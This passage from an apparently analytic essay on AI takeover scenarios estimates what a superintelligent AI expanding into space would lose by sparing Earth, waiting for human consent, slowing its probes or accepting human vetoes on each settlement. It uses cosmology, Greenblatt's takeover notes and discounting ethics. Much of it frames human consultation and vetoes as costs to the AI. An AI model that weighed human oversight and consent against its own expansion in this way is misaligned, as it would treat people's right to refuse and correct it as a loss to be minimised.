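Adding supernovas, exploding stars that astronomers use to measure distances, gave between 2.8 and 4.2 sigma, depending on the sample. Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026) recount in *Supernovae Unite* how the strongest of these results fell to about 3.2 sigma after other researchers corrected the calibration and the treatment of dust. They merged two of the main samples into a set of 2,884 likely supernovas and found a 3.3 sigma preference for a changing w. A Bayesian comparison, which penalises a theory for extra adjustable numbers, showed only a weak preference.

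Other results from 2026 are similar. *SPT-3G D1* (2026), which used the South Pole Telescope, reports that two of the three supernova samples now give less than 3 sigma evidence for a changing w. Adame, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *DESI DR2 Results IV*, added a more precise measurement of the expansion about 11 billion years ago. They found 2.7 sigma evidence with the microwave background, and 3.2 sigma when they also included supernovas. On its own, the new measurement agrees very well with a constant and differs by about 2 sigma from the changing-w model's prediction.

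Some cosmologists are more confident. The astrophysicist Catherine Heymans told Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, that she was "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. The final results of the Dark Energy Survey, a separate project, don't quite fit the standard model either, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026). A better test should come in 2027, when the analysis of DESI's full five-year map of 47 million galaxies and quasars is expected, according to Centrum.cz's Czech news report *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*. For now, a changing w is a serious possibility but has not been established.

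How much would it matter? Let a be the size of the universe relative to today. The distance to the horizon is:

r = 14.4 billion light years × ∫ da ÷ (a² × E), from a = 1 to infinity

where E² = 0.305 × a⁻³ + 0.695 × a^(−3(1 + w))

With w at −1, this gives 16.5 billion light years. Camilleri and colleagues estimate that w is about −0.86 today. If w stayed at that value, the horizon would be at 20.9 billion light years and a year's delay would lose 3 ÷ 20.9 billion, or one part in 7 billion. The AI could reach twice as much matter, so Earth's share would halve. Earth's delay equivalent would fall by nearly 40%, to about 1 nanosecond.

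The result is very different if w keeps changing. The usual formula makes w a straight-line function of a, and the best fit by Camilleri and colleagues is:

w = −0.86 − 0.60 × (1 − a)

Under this formula, w rises above −1/3 when distances are 1.9 times what they are today. Dark energy then thins out until it hardly matters, expansion slows, and the horizon disappears. No galaxy would ever move out of reach, so delay would lose nothing in this way. But *TDCOSMO 2026* (2026), a study of the expansion rate using galaxies that bend light, describes the formula as a convenient mathematical expansion, not a physical model. Researchers chose it to fit the past, and it may be badly wrong about the future.

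Even without a horizon, the AI might not have unlimited resources. Ord points out that most matter may have decayed by the time the AI reached the furthest galaxies. Schilling mentions a remote possibility that expansion will reverse and the universe will collapse in a "Big Crunch". The collapse would set a deadline, so delay would again leave the AI fewer years to use its resources.

### Rival civilisations

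So far this section has assumed that the AI has no competitors. If other civilisations are also spreading between galaxies, they will already have claimed some of what it could reach. The economist Robin Hanson and his colleagues call such civilisations "grabby aliens". Ord calculates that a civilisation at our own cosmic time could compete with us for a galaxy only if it were within 33 billion light years of us, twice the radius of our reachable universe.

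He credits S. Jay Olson with much of the theory of how civilisations expand on this scale. The border between two of them lies where both would arrive at the same moment. Suppose a rival 10 billion light years away sets out at the same time as the AI and at the same speed, close to that of light. They meet halfway, at 5 billion light years. If the AI leaves a year late, the rival gets half a light year further before they meet. With rivals like this on every side, a year's delay loses roughly:

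3 × 0.5 light years ÷ 5 billion light years = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰

This is one part in 3.3 billion, a bit less than twice the loss in an empty universe. Closer rivals would increase the loss further, to one part in 670 million if the border were at 1 billion light years.

Rivals would also make Earth a larger share of the matter available to the AI. With the border at 5 billion light years, the AI could have only about a thirty-sixth of the matter it could otherwise reach. Because its border would be so much smaller, waiting would lose it about one galaxy every seven years instead of three a year, so the delay that loses as much matter as sparing Earth would rise from 1.7 to about 37 nanoseconds.

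An AI could not rule out rivals by looking at the sky. Ord shows that if a civilisation expands at half the speed of light, we can't see it until it has come halfway to us. One that expands at nearly the speed of light would arrive almost as soon as we saw it.

The value lost when a rival takes galaxies depends on what the rival does with them. If it would fill them with lives as good as those the AI would have created, an impartial AI has little reason to hurry. If it would leave them barren, losing them to the rival is as bad as losing them beyond the horizon. If it would fill them with suffering, losing them to the rival is worse.

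## Sparing a living Earth while industry grows

Earth's delay equivalent of about two nanoseconds comes from comparing the planet's matter with everything the AI will eventually control. But at the start, Earth is all the AI controls. Its factories, mines and power stations are all there, and so are the people. If it has to keep the air breathable and the oceans cool, its industry will probably grow more slowly, which would delay its first probes.

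Sparing a living Earth therefore leaves the planet's own matter unused and also delays start-up, and the delay loses much more. At one part in 5 billion a year, one extra year of start-up loses more than 10¹⁶ times the planet's share of the usable matter.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt estimated this delay in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) and in his replies to comments on it. The last column below converts his estimates at the rate of 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year.

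| What the AI does | Delay | Greenblatt's estimate of the share lost | Share lost, from the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans people's brains and runs the copies on computers | no figure | about 10⁻¹², perhaps less | |
| Keeps people physically alive, for instance in shelters | probably under a month, very likely under a year | probably well under 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ for a month, 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a year |
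| Avoids wrecking Earth | under three years, probably under one | around 10⁻⁹, probably less | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a year, 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for three |
| Gives people a whole star a few decades later | none | far below 10⁻²⁰ | |

The two sets of figures agree well. His figure for brain scans, a trillionth, would correspond to a delay of about two days. The star makes almost no difference, because in a month of delay the AI loses as much usable matter as more than 4 billion Suns contain.

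Greenblatt's estimates of the delays are judgements. He calls the essay "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic and doesn't show how he arrived at a month or three years.

One commenter doubted Greenblatt's suggestion, made in an earlier discussion, that keeping people alive could take at most a thousand times as many resources as storing them digitally, because feeding and housing people for generations should take vastly more than storing their scans. Greenblatt replied that the upkeep hardly matters, since the AI will soon have so many stars. The important factor is the early delay, and the AI has to spend time gathering people whether it plans to scan them or shelter them. The commenter accepted that the main questions were how long the AI slows down at the start and how much it values what it loses during that time.

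They also disagreed about where the AI should build first. The commenter hadn't done a calculation but suspected it would make a big difference whether the AI built its solar collectors out of Earth or left Earth mostly working and started with the Moon and then Mercury, which would make some delays harder to avoid. Greenblatt answered that an AI that only wanted to keep people alive could use Earth at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, pause while people moved in, and then carry on. He based his estimate of less than a month on this plan, assuming fast AI progress. He thought moving more of the growth into space to avoid destroying Earth would take up to three years. The commenter agreed that this was a small fraction but still thought it was a lot of galaxies to lose. At three galaxies a year, a three-year delay would lose about nine.

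Moving people into shelters or scanning their brains would save time, but an AI that may do only what is permissible could hardly force either on them. It would have to ask 8 billion people whether they would accept living in shelters while machines ruined the planet, and getting their answers could easily take longer than the year or two that the shelters would save. The relevant estimate for such an AI is therefore the one that assumes Earth is spared.

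Shelters for people wouldn't do much for other species either. Another commenter pointed out that an AI that also cared about animals would have far more creatures to protect, and would have to deal with the complexity of whole ecosystems to do it. Greenblatt accepted this, though he thought an AI would more naturally care about people's preferences.

### Starting with less

Suppose that industry doubles in size every D years. An AI that starts with k times less of it needs log₂ k doublings just to reach the point where it could have begun. It then stays behind by the same amount of time at every later stage:

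delay = D × log₂ k

It makes no difference how large the industry eventually has to be. If the AI starts with a thousandth of what it could have had, it needs about ten extra doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The delay and the share lost are:

10 × 1 month = 10 months, or 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, if industry doubles every month

10 × 1 year = 10 years, or 1.8 × 10⁻⁹, if industry doubles every year

This delay would stay under three years only if industry doubled at least every three and a half months. If it doubled only once a year, three years of growth would make up for a starting size at most eight times smaller.

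A rule that slows growth, unlike one that shrinks the starting stock, causes a delay that keeps getting longer for as long as the rule applies. If each doubling takes D′ years instead of D, the delay after n doublings is n × (D′ − D).

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used the US government's tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work and it reinvested everything it made. With production methods from 2017, output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Without fossil fuels, doubling would take closer to two years than one. Over six doublings, a rule against fossil fuels could alone delay the AI by nearly six years.

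The first doublings would be even slower, because there are few robots or automated factories at the start. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and to double again in another two.

A superintelligent AI would presumably find better methods. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 4*, Binder designed a solar power system to grow as fast as possible. Its panels are thin plastic films that only have to last a year, because old panels soon become a small share of a fleet that keeps doubling. He found that the system could produce enough energy to double itself every ten days to a month, counting the factories that make it and the time to move materials between them. This estimate considers only the limit that energy places on growth. He thinks robots and computer chips, which need longer supply chains, might limit growth more.

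Starting a thousand times smaller could therefore cause a delay of anywhere from less than a year to 20 years. Greenblatt's three years is plausible if industry doubles every few months, but too short if the AI is limited to today's methods and k is large. According to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), almost nobody has tried to estimate how long specific projects of this kind would take with advanced AI. Epoch AI could think of only one public example, Binder's solar design.

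All this assumes that the AI has no competitor on Earth. Greenblatt makes an exception for several AIs that are racing to expand and can't agree to slow down. An AI that falls behind by one doubling ends up half the size of its rival, and one that falls behind by ten ends up a thousandth of the size. A delay that would lose a lone AI a billionth of its resources could therefore lose an AI in a race almost everything.

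### How much heat Earth can take

An AI that spares Earth has to stop expanding there sooner, and the main physical reason is heat. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, even if they emit no carbon dioxide. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate that human energy use now adds about 0.04 watts for each square metre of Earth's surface, which is too little to matter. With their figures for Earth, the formula for the warming is:

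warming = 288 K × [(1 + Q ÷ 238)^¼ − 1]

Here Q is the waste heat in watts per square metre, 238 is the sunlight Earth absorbs in the same units, and 288 K (15°C) is the planet's average temperature. The formula leaves out changes in the atmosphere, such as extra water vapour, so the real warming would probably be greater.

| Warming | Waste heat (W/m²) | Multiple of today's | Doublings from today |
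|---|---|---|---|
| 1 K | 3.3 | 80 | 6 |
| 6 K | 20 | 500 | 9 |
| 42 K | 170 | 4,300 | 12 |
| 85 K | 430 | 11,000 | 13 |

Balbi and Lingam take the 6 K threshold from a modelling study in which rapid warming of about that size was enough to collapse biodiversity worldwide. At 12 K, large parts of Earth could become uninhabitable for people. At about 42 K, enough water vapour would rise high into the atmosphere for the planet to start losing its oceans to space. In the last row, the average surface temperature reaches 100°C.

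These limits are a long way off at ordinary rates of growth. Balbi and Lingam calculate that growth of 1% a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. In *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, Abbot and Malani (2025) are more hopeful that growth could continue for millennia. But if energy use doubled every year, Earth would warm by 6 K in nine years.

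Heat limits even an AI with no concern for life, because its machines have to work too. Suppose that such an AI lets the surface reach 100°C before it moves its growth into space, while an AI that spares Earth stops at 1 K of warming. If each can launch industry in proportion to what it has built, the careful AI starts in space with 130 times less:

log₂ 130 ≈ 7 doublings

Sparing a living Earth would cause a delay of seven months if industry in space doubled every month, or seven years if it doubled every year. The shares lost would be about 10⁻¹⁰ and 1.3 × 10⁻⁹, respectively.

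Solar power on Earth's surface adds less heat, since most of the sunlight would have warmed the planet anyway. The added heat comes only from light that Earth would otherwise have reflected, which is about 30% of what perfectly dark and efficient panels would collect. But panels take up land. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 4*, Binder estimates that covering all of Earth's land would yield about 6,000 trillion watts, over 300 times what the world uses now. If people let the AI cover only 1% of the land, it would get a hundredth of that, again a difference of about seven doublings. The AI could instead collect sunlight in space and beam it down, but all of that extra energy would end up as heat on Earth.

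Most of the growth has to happen off Earth, even if Earth is not spared. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* puts the limit for solar power on Earth at about 3,000 times today's energy capture, and the limit for solar power elsewhere in the solar system at about a billion times more than that. This allows about 12 doublings on Earth and another 30 in space.

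### Starting from Mercury

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how industry in space might grow. Machines on Mercury would dig up the planet and turn it into a Dyson swarm, a huge number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The collectors would send power back to Mercury, so the machines could dig faster and build more collectors.

They assume that the machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels, that a third of the sunlight reaching the collectors becomes usable power, and that a tenth of this power goes into launching material off Mercury. They also assume that half of Mercury is suitable for making collectors, and that it takes five years to turn a batch of rock into collectors and put them in the right orbits.

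Under these assumptions, the machines take Mercury apart completely in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. The finished swarm has enough collectors to cover a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance, an area of 4.2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres. Growing to that size from one square kilometre takes about 55 doublings, so the average doubling time is:

31.2 years ÷ 55 ≈ 0.57 years, or 7 months

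If the AI could send only a thousandth as much equipment at the start, the ten extra doublings would add about six years.

Even an AI that was free to dismantle Earth would probably begin with Mercury. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 million joules, compared with about 63 million for Earth, and sunlight at Mercury is nearly seven times as strong as at Earth. The AI also needs little from Earth to get started. A square kilometre of panels would weigh about 4,000 tonnes at the swarm's planned 4 kg per square metre, and the machines for digging and building would add to that. By sparing Earth, the AI mainly gives up the use of its surface as a workshop in the early years.

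The schedule may be too fast, though, because Mercury has a heat problem of its own. Armstrong and Sandberg mention that cooling the core could be difficult, but they don't calculate how much heat the work would release. Pulling the whole planet apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If that is a tenth of the energy the machines use, they use 1.8 × 10³¹ joules altogether. Spread over the last four years and over Mercury's present surface, this comes to:

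1.8 × 10³¹ J ÷ (1.26 × 10⁸ s × 7.5 × 10¹³ m²) ≈ 1.9 × 10⁹ W/m²

To radiate this much heat, a surface would have to be at about 13,500 K, more than twice as hot as the surface of the Sun. The machines would have to do nearly all the processing in orbit, where they could spread out radiators, or work much more slowly.

The AI doesn't need the whole swarm before it can leave. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a complete swarm could launch probes to every galaxy within range in at most six hours. A thousandth of the swarm could do the same in 250 days, and the AI would have it about six years earlier. The collectors could also be much thinner than the half-millimetre of iron that Mercury's mass allows, since Armstrong and Sandberg expect them to be mostly film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick. If the collectors were a hundred times lighter, a thousandth of the swarm would need only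 a hundred-thousandth as much material. Lifting that material over four years would keep Mercury's surface at about 760 K, not far above its midday temperature now.

The six hours depend on each probe carrying a 30-gram payload, which must be able to build an entire industry when it arrives. If the payload weighed 500 tonnes, which Armstrong and Sandberg treat as an upper limit, the launches would take 750 to 11,400 years even with the complete swarm. An AI with such heavy payloads would have a much longer start-up phase whether or not it spared Earth.

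If the schedule of 31 years is about right, it also gives a rough ceiling for the loss from sparing Earth. Imagine that an AI which ruined the planet could launch its probes at once, while one that spared it had to wait the full 31 years. The second AI would lose:

31 × 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 5.7 × 10⁻⁹

This loss is about a hundred galaxies, ten times the loss from a three-year delay. Even with the three-year delay, an AI would lose more usable matter, though less starlight, than it would by reserving the Milky Way. It might therefore give up more by keeping Earth habitable while it builds than by leaving people the whole galaxy afterwards.

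## Expanding more slowly, and vetoes that never end

A century of deliberation loses the AI about two parts in 100 million of what it could have had, provided it then expands at nearly the speed of light and never has to ask again. People might not agree to that. They might want it to expand slowly, so that a message from Earth could overtake the probes if they changed their minds. If the message leaves T years after a probe travelling at a fraction f of light speed, and we ignore the expansion of space, it catches the probe at a distance in light years of:

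T × f ÷ (1 − f)

A message sent a million years after launch would catch probes flying at 99% of light speed when they were 99 million light years away. If the probes flew at half the speed of light, it would catch them only a million light years away. People might also want to approve each settlement separately, or they might refuse altogether.

### What a slower AI can reach

A probe that maintains a fraction f of the speed of light has a range of f × 16.5 billion light years, so the AI can reach f³ of the galaxies that are reachable at light speed. At half the speed of light, it can reach an eighth of them.

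The AI has to keep accelerating its probes to hold a constant speed, because a coasting probe slows down relative to the galaxies it passes as space expands. According to Sandberg's *Space races* (2018), a probe that leaves at half the speed of light and only coasts has a range of about 4 billion light years. If it stops every billion years to accelerate again, it gets 86% further. In volume, the coasting probe reaches less than 2% of the reachable universe instead of about 12%. The stops take little time. According to Olson and Ord's *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021), travel between galaxies takes so much longer than everything else that the frontier moves almost as fast as the spacecraft.

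A late start loses a slow AI the same share as a fast one. After a delay of T years, with T small compared with 16.5 billion, light can still cover 16.5 billion − T light years of the map, and the probe can cover f times that. The share of the original volume that remains is:

[f × (16.5 billion − T)]³ ÷ [f × 16.5 billion]³ = (1 − T ÷ 16.5 billion)³

The f cancels, so the loss per year of delay is still 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Ord finds that this holds well between 2% and 100% of light speed. A slower AI would not get far enough for the clumps of galaxies and the gaps between them to average out, so its losses would depend on what was nearby. Below about 0.2%, its probes might not escape the Milky Way.

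Earth and the Milky Way make up a larger share of what a slower-expanding AI can reach, so their delay equivalents grow by a factor of 1 ÷ f³.

| Speed of expansion | Share of reachable universe | Earth's delay equivalent, by usable mass | Milky Way's delay equivalent, by usable mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of light speed | 1 | 0.2 to 2 nanoseconds | 40 days to 11 months |
| 50% | 1/8 | 2 to 14 nanoseconds | 11 months to 7 years |
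| 10% | 1/1,000 | 0.2 to 2 microseconds | 110 to 920 years |
| 2% | 1/125,000 | 0.03 to 0.2 milliseconds | 14,000 to 115,000 years |

Even if the AI expands at only 2% of light speed, any real consultation still loses more usable matter than sparing Earth does. But at a tenth of light speed, a century of deliberation no longer loses more than leaving people the Milky Way.

### A permanent slowdown

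Suppose that people let the AI leave at once but make it travel 1% more slowly for ever. Its range shrinks by 1%, and the volume it loses is:

1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%

For an AI that would otherwise travel at light speed, 1% of the range is 165 million light years. A late start takes one light year off the range for each year of delay, so the AI would have to start about 165 million years late to lose as much. The f cancels here too. For any small fraction s of its speed that the AI gives up permanently:

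delay equivalent = s × 16.5 billion years

Waiting a century therefore loses as much as a permanent slowdown of 6 parts in a billion. For an AI travelling at close to light speed, that means going slower by 1.8 metres per second, a brisk walking pace.

A temporary slowdown loses far less than a permanent one. If the AI travels 1% more slowly for the first thousand years and then speeds up, it ends up only ten years behind. People who want it to be careful at first are in effect asking for a short delay, even if they call it a speed limit.

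The 3% assumes that probes stop to accelerate again. If they coast all the way, a lower launch speed does more damage. Once distances have grown by a factor a, a coasting probe's speed as a fraction of light speed is:

p ÷ √(a² + p²), where p = f ÷ √(1 − f²) and f is its launch speed

Multiplying light's progress across the map by this fraction at each moment gives a range of 14.2 billion light years for a launch at 99% of light speed and 13.3 billion for 98%. Launching at the slower speed loses 17% of the volume, as much as a delay of a billion years.

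### How fast probes could go

Braking is the main difficulty, because a probe can leave its launch equipment at home but has to carry whatever it needs to stop. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a fusion rocket delivering their 30-gram payload would need a mass of about 14 tonnes to stop from 80% of light speed, and more than a billion tonnes to stop from 99%. With antimatter as fuel, about 3 kg would be enough for 99%. They therefore assume 50% of light speed for fission, 80% for fusion and 99% for antimatter. At those speeds, coasting probes could reach about 116 million, 762 million and 4.1 billion galaxies respectively, so the choice of engine changes the AI's reach by a factor of 36. The expansion of space could do much of the braking for the most distant targets, although Ord warns that relying on it could cut a probe's range by as much as half.

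Dust can also destroy probes, because at 99% of light speed a speck of 1.5 billionths of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the AI would have to send about 31 unshielded probes to a distant galaxy for one to arrive. This number grows exponentially with the amount of dust, so if there were ten times as many dangerous specks, the AI would need 31¹⁰ probes, or nearly 10¹⁵, for each galaxy.

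According to *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* (2026), a shield of graphite or quartz about a centimetre thick should protect an interstellar spacecraft from all but the largest dust grains. Gas does less harm, at least on short trips. *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium* (2016) estimates that it would damage a quartz surface to a depth of about a tenth of a millimetre on the way to the nearest star system. Gas also hardly slows a large probe, but *Analytical Scaling of Relativistic Drag in the Interstellar Medium* (2026) finds that the hull would have to absorb tens of megawatts. In *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight*, Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015) put the safe speed inside a galaxy at roughly two thirds of light speed, and expect far fewer dangerous collisions in the emptier space between galaxies.

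Energy is less of a constraint, as long as payloads are small.

### Waiting for faster probes

If a tiny permanent slowdown loses so much, a tiny permanent gain in speed must be worth a long wait. Ord says a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft one part in 5 billion faster. But volume grows with the cube of speed, so about a third of that gain, one part in 16.5 billion or less than 2 centimetres per second, would make up for the year.

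Sandberg gives the rule for a single destination. A probe that leaves d years later, at speed v₂ instead of v₁, still arrives first if:

L × (1 ÷ v₁ − 1 ÷ v₂) > d

Here L is the distance in light years and the speeds are fractions of light speed. In the LessWrong post *To reduce astronomical waste*, Armstrong argues that an extra 0.1% of speed would be worth a million-year wait. By the formula above, that gain is worth 16.5 million years, so he is right by a wide margin. The exceptions are galaxies within about a billion light years, which the AI would reach later than if it had left at once.

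*Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (Heller, 2017) examined when a traveller to nearby stars should stop waiting for faster craft and leave. It found that the speed record for vehicles and probes had grown by 4.7% a year between a steam locomotive of 1804 and the Voyager 1 spacecraft. If that growth continued, there would be no point in delaying a trip that already took less than about 22 years. More generally, a traveller should leave once the yearly percentage gain in speed falls below one divided by the travel time in years. For a trip to the edge of the reachable universe, that threshold is again about one part in 16.5 billion a year.

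The speed of light limits how much an AI can gain from faster probes. If its probes already travel at 99% of light speed, they can go at most 1% faster, which would make up for a wait of about 165 million years. To make up for a century's wait, the probes must start out at least 6 parts in a billion slower than light. Any probe meets this condition if time on it passes less than about 9,000 times more slowly than on Earth. At 99% of light speed, time passes seven times more slowly, and Sandberg expects radiation and heat to start damaging ordinary materials when the factor is only a few, so there would almost certainly be room to make the probes faster.

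But several commenters under Armstrong's post thought the AI wouldn't have to wait in order to improve. One pointed out that launching slow probes now doesn't prevent anyone from launching faster ones later. Others said that early settlements would supply more resources for research, and that anyone who held back might lose out to a competitor.

These are good objections to waiting for its own sake. But being able to launch twice also means the AI loses less by waiting for consent. Suppose it has no rivals and needs a century of research to build its fastest probes. The probes that settle the furthest galaxies will then leave after a century, whether or not slower ones went first. If people spend that century deliberating, no additional galaxies become unreachable, although the AI gets to some of the nearer ones later. The full yearly loss applies only once its probes are about as fast as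 they will ever be.

### Asking Earth about every settlement

A standing veto could be a rule that each new settlement must report to Earth and wait for permission before it uses its galaxy. The journey out, the report and the answer each cover the same distance, and even if the probe travels at nearly light speed, together they can cover at most 16.5 billion light years on the map. The settlement can therefore be at most 5.5 billion light years away. Cutting the radius to a third leaves 1/27 of the volume, or about 740 million galaxies. The AI loses 96% of what it could have had, as much as it would lose by waiting about 19 billion years before leaving.

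Ord calculates a similar limit for explorers who only have to go out and report back. That takes two legs instead of three, so they can go half the radius, or 8.2 billion light years, within a region that contains around 2 billion galaxies. If they also had to wait for an answer, 70% of that volume would be out of reach.

Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, gives the general formula. If a settlement and its home galaxy have to exchange n signals after the probe arrives, the greatest possible distance is:

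f × 16.5 billion light years ÷ (1 + f × n)

| Speed | No contact needed | Report only (n = 1) | Report and answer (n = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of light speed | 100% | 12.5% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.075% | 0.058% |

All the percentages are shares of the reachable universe. A slow AI loses a smaller proportion of its range to the veto than a fast one does, because signals take little time compared with its journeys. But it never ends up with more galaxies than the fast one.

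These limits assume that people will wait as long as it takes. Settlers a billion light years away would wait more than 2 billion years for their answer, and those at the edge would wait for ever. Closer settlements could hold a conversation. Olson calculates that one in NGC 300, a galaxy 6 million light years away, could exchange about 2,770 signals with the Milky Way before the expansion of the universe cut them off. For the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light years away, the number is about 70.

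The veto excludes even more if people insist on approving each step before the AI takes the next one. Suppose it advances in hops of h light years at nearly light speed. After the kth hop, the question and answer have to cover 2 × k × h light years. For N hops, the total is:

h × (N² + 2N) = 16.5 billion light years

If each hop is 10 million light years, the AI can make 39 of them. That gives it a range of 390 million light years, which includes roughly 260,000 galaxies out of 20 billion. Shorter hops would reduce the range further. If settlers could instead go ahead unless Earth objected, the AI would avoid these losses for as long as Earth didn't object.

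All these limits depend on an event horizon. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), one exists only if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Without one, an answer from Earth could eventually reach any settlement, and the rule would only cause very long delays.

The loss also depends on whether a settlement matters if nobody at home can ever hear from it. Olson discusses Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that cares only about its home region and gathers distant resources to serve it. This AI could not bring anything back from beyond half the radius, so nothing out there would be of use to it. With the approval rule, it would need four legs instead of two, because the resources would have to travel home after the answer arrived. It would keep 1/64 of the reachable universe instead of 1/8, losing 87.5% of what it could use. Olson compares distant settlements to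 great-great-grandchildren, whom people care about even though they will never meet them, and on that view the loss is the full 96%.

### A refusal that never ends

People might forbid the AI to leave the Local Group. It would then have 55 galaxies instead of 20 billion, the same as if it had waited 150 billion years.

This is a near-total loss only if value grows in proportion to power. If each tenfold increase in power adds the same amount to how good things are for people, the Local Group provides about 74% of the possible benefit, barely more than the Milky Way alone would. People who refused would give up only about a quarter of what they could have had for themselves. An AI that counted every potential life equally would regard the same refusal as losing practically everything.

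When the AI asks for consent, it doesn't know what people will say. If value is linear, the expected loss from a permanent refusal is roughly equal to its probability. Dividing by the yearly loss turns that probability into years. For a chance of one in a million:

10⁻⁶ ÷ (1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year) ≈ 5,500 years

For the AI, a one in 55 million chance of permanent refusal is as bad as a century's wait. Unless permanent refusal is extremely unlikely, the AI stands to lose more from being refused than from waiting for an answer.

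A refusal that people can reconsider is much less serious than a permanent one. Suppose the AI asks once a century, and each time people have a 1% chance of agreeing. It waits 10,000 years on average, which loses about two millionths of the total. If the first refusal instead binds every later generation, the AI has a 99% chance of never leaving the Local Group.

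## How discounting changes the comparison

So far, a good life has counted the same whether it comes next year or in ten billion years. If later goods count for less, each year of delay loses a larger share of the total value. Distant galaxies also count for less, because the AI can only reach them late, so Earth makes up a larger share of the total. Both losses therefore grow, but the loss from sparing Earth's matter grows faster.

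### Reasons to count later goods for less

Economists usually work out a discount rate with an equation named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher:

discount rate = δ + η × g

Here δ is the rate of pure time preference, g is the yearly rate at which people get richer, and η measures how quickly the value of extra wealth falls as people get richer. Greaves (2017) points out in *Discounting for Public Policy* that some figures for δ actually measure the chance that nobody will be around to enjoy the good. Time preference, risk and diminishing returns need separate treatment because they affect the AI's choice differently.

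In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. He may have been less sure in private. Beard and Kaczmarek's *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* quotes a passage in which he wrote that in his picture of the world "the stars are as small as three-penny bits", and that he applied the same perspective to time.

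In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit rejects time preference outright. He compares it to discounting for distance, and says nobody thinks we may care less about the effects of our acts at some percentage per yard. At a discount rate of 5% a year, one death from escaped radiation next year would outweigh hundreds of millions of deaths in 400 years. Parfit thinks people who discount usually have some other reason in mind, such as uncertainty or the greater wealth of later generations, and should discount for that instead.

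Greaves lists the philosopher John Broome among the many writers who agree, and gives a further argument. Suppose that Sarah could live in this century or the next, and that living in the next would make her slightly better off and affect nobody else. Someone who discounts may still have to say that it would be worse overall for her to live later.

The best-known argument for time preference comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who calculated that without it people might have to save over two thirds of their income for their successors. Parfit replies that no generation has to make more than a certain sacrifice, which limits its duty without making later lives less important.

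In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen defends time preference as a kind of partiality, on which a generation may care more about its children than about remote descendants. Parfit accepted that this might hold for the first few generations, but he doubted that the fifteenth should matter more than the sixteenth.

Beard and Kaczmarek appeal to fairness. In one of their examples, a disaster traps miners in two shafts, A and B, joined by a one-way tunnel from A to B. People in either shaft can help those in B, but only people in A can help those in A, so rescuers in A should put their own shaft first. Similarly, only people alive now can help others alive now. The argument works less well for an AI that will still exist in a billion years, because it can help later people too. And if an AI discounts because it owes special care to people now alive, it has even more reason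 to respect their wishes.

Experts still disagree about δ. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, found a median of 0.075% a year among philosophers who work on discounting and 0.5% among economists, though only 14 philosophers gave a number. Both groups favoured an overall discount rate of about 2%, mostly because they expect people to get richer.

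That part of the rate doesn't carry over to the AI's choice. If value is linear in resources, η is zero. If each tenfold increase in power adds the same benefit, a small loss of resources matters about 77 times less than it would under linear value, because going from today's power to all the starlight in reach takes 33.5 tenfold increases. But the losses from receding galaxies and from sparing Earth both shrink by this factor, so sparing Earth is still equivalent to a delay of about two nanoseconds.

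Risk is a better reason to discount. If everything has the same small chance of ending each year, a distant good may never arrive, and discounting for that risk uses the same arithmetic as time preference. The economist Nicholas Stern allowed 0.1% a year for the risk of human extinction in his review of climate change. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest using the human death rate, about 0.8% a year, on a view that counts only people now alive, although that rate would rise as those people aged.

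The risk may not stay constant, however, because a civilisation on one planet is probably easier to destroy than one spread across many stars. Suppose the risk is 0.1% a year until the AI leaves and almost zero afterwards. Each year of waiting then loses 0.1% of everything, unless people use the time to make the future safer. Distant galaxies keep nearly their full value, so Earth is still at most 10⁻²⁶ of the total. Its delay equivalent falls to:

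10⁻²⁶ ÷ (0.001 per year) = 10⁻²³ years ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ seconds

A risk like this further strengthens the claim that waiting loses more than sparing Earth's matter does. The rest of this section uses a constant discount rate, which affects both sides of the comparison.

### What a year of waiting loses

At a constant rate r, a good that arrives in t years counts for exp(−rt) as much as the same good today. If the AI starts T years late and everything afterwards happens in the same order, it loses:

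share lost = 1 − exp(−r × T)

| Yearly rate | Where the rate comes from | Loss from a year's delay | Loss from a century's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075% | Median philosopher's time preference | 0.075% | 7% |
| 0.1% | Stern's allowance for extinction | 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.5% | Median economist's time preference | 0.5% | 39% |
| 1% | A round figure | 1% | 63% |

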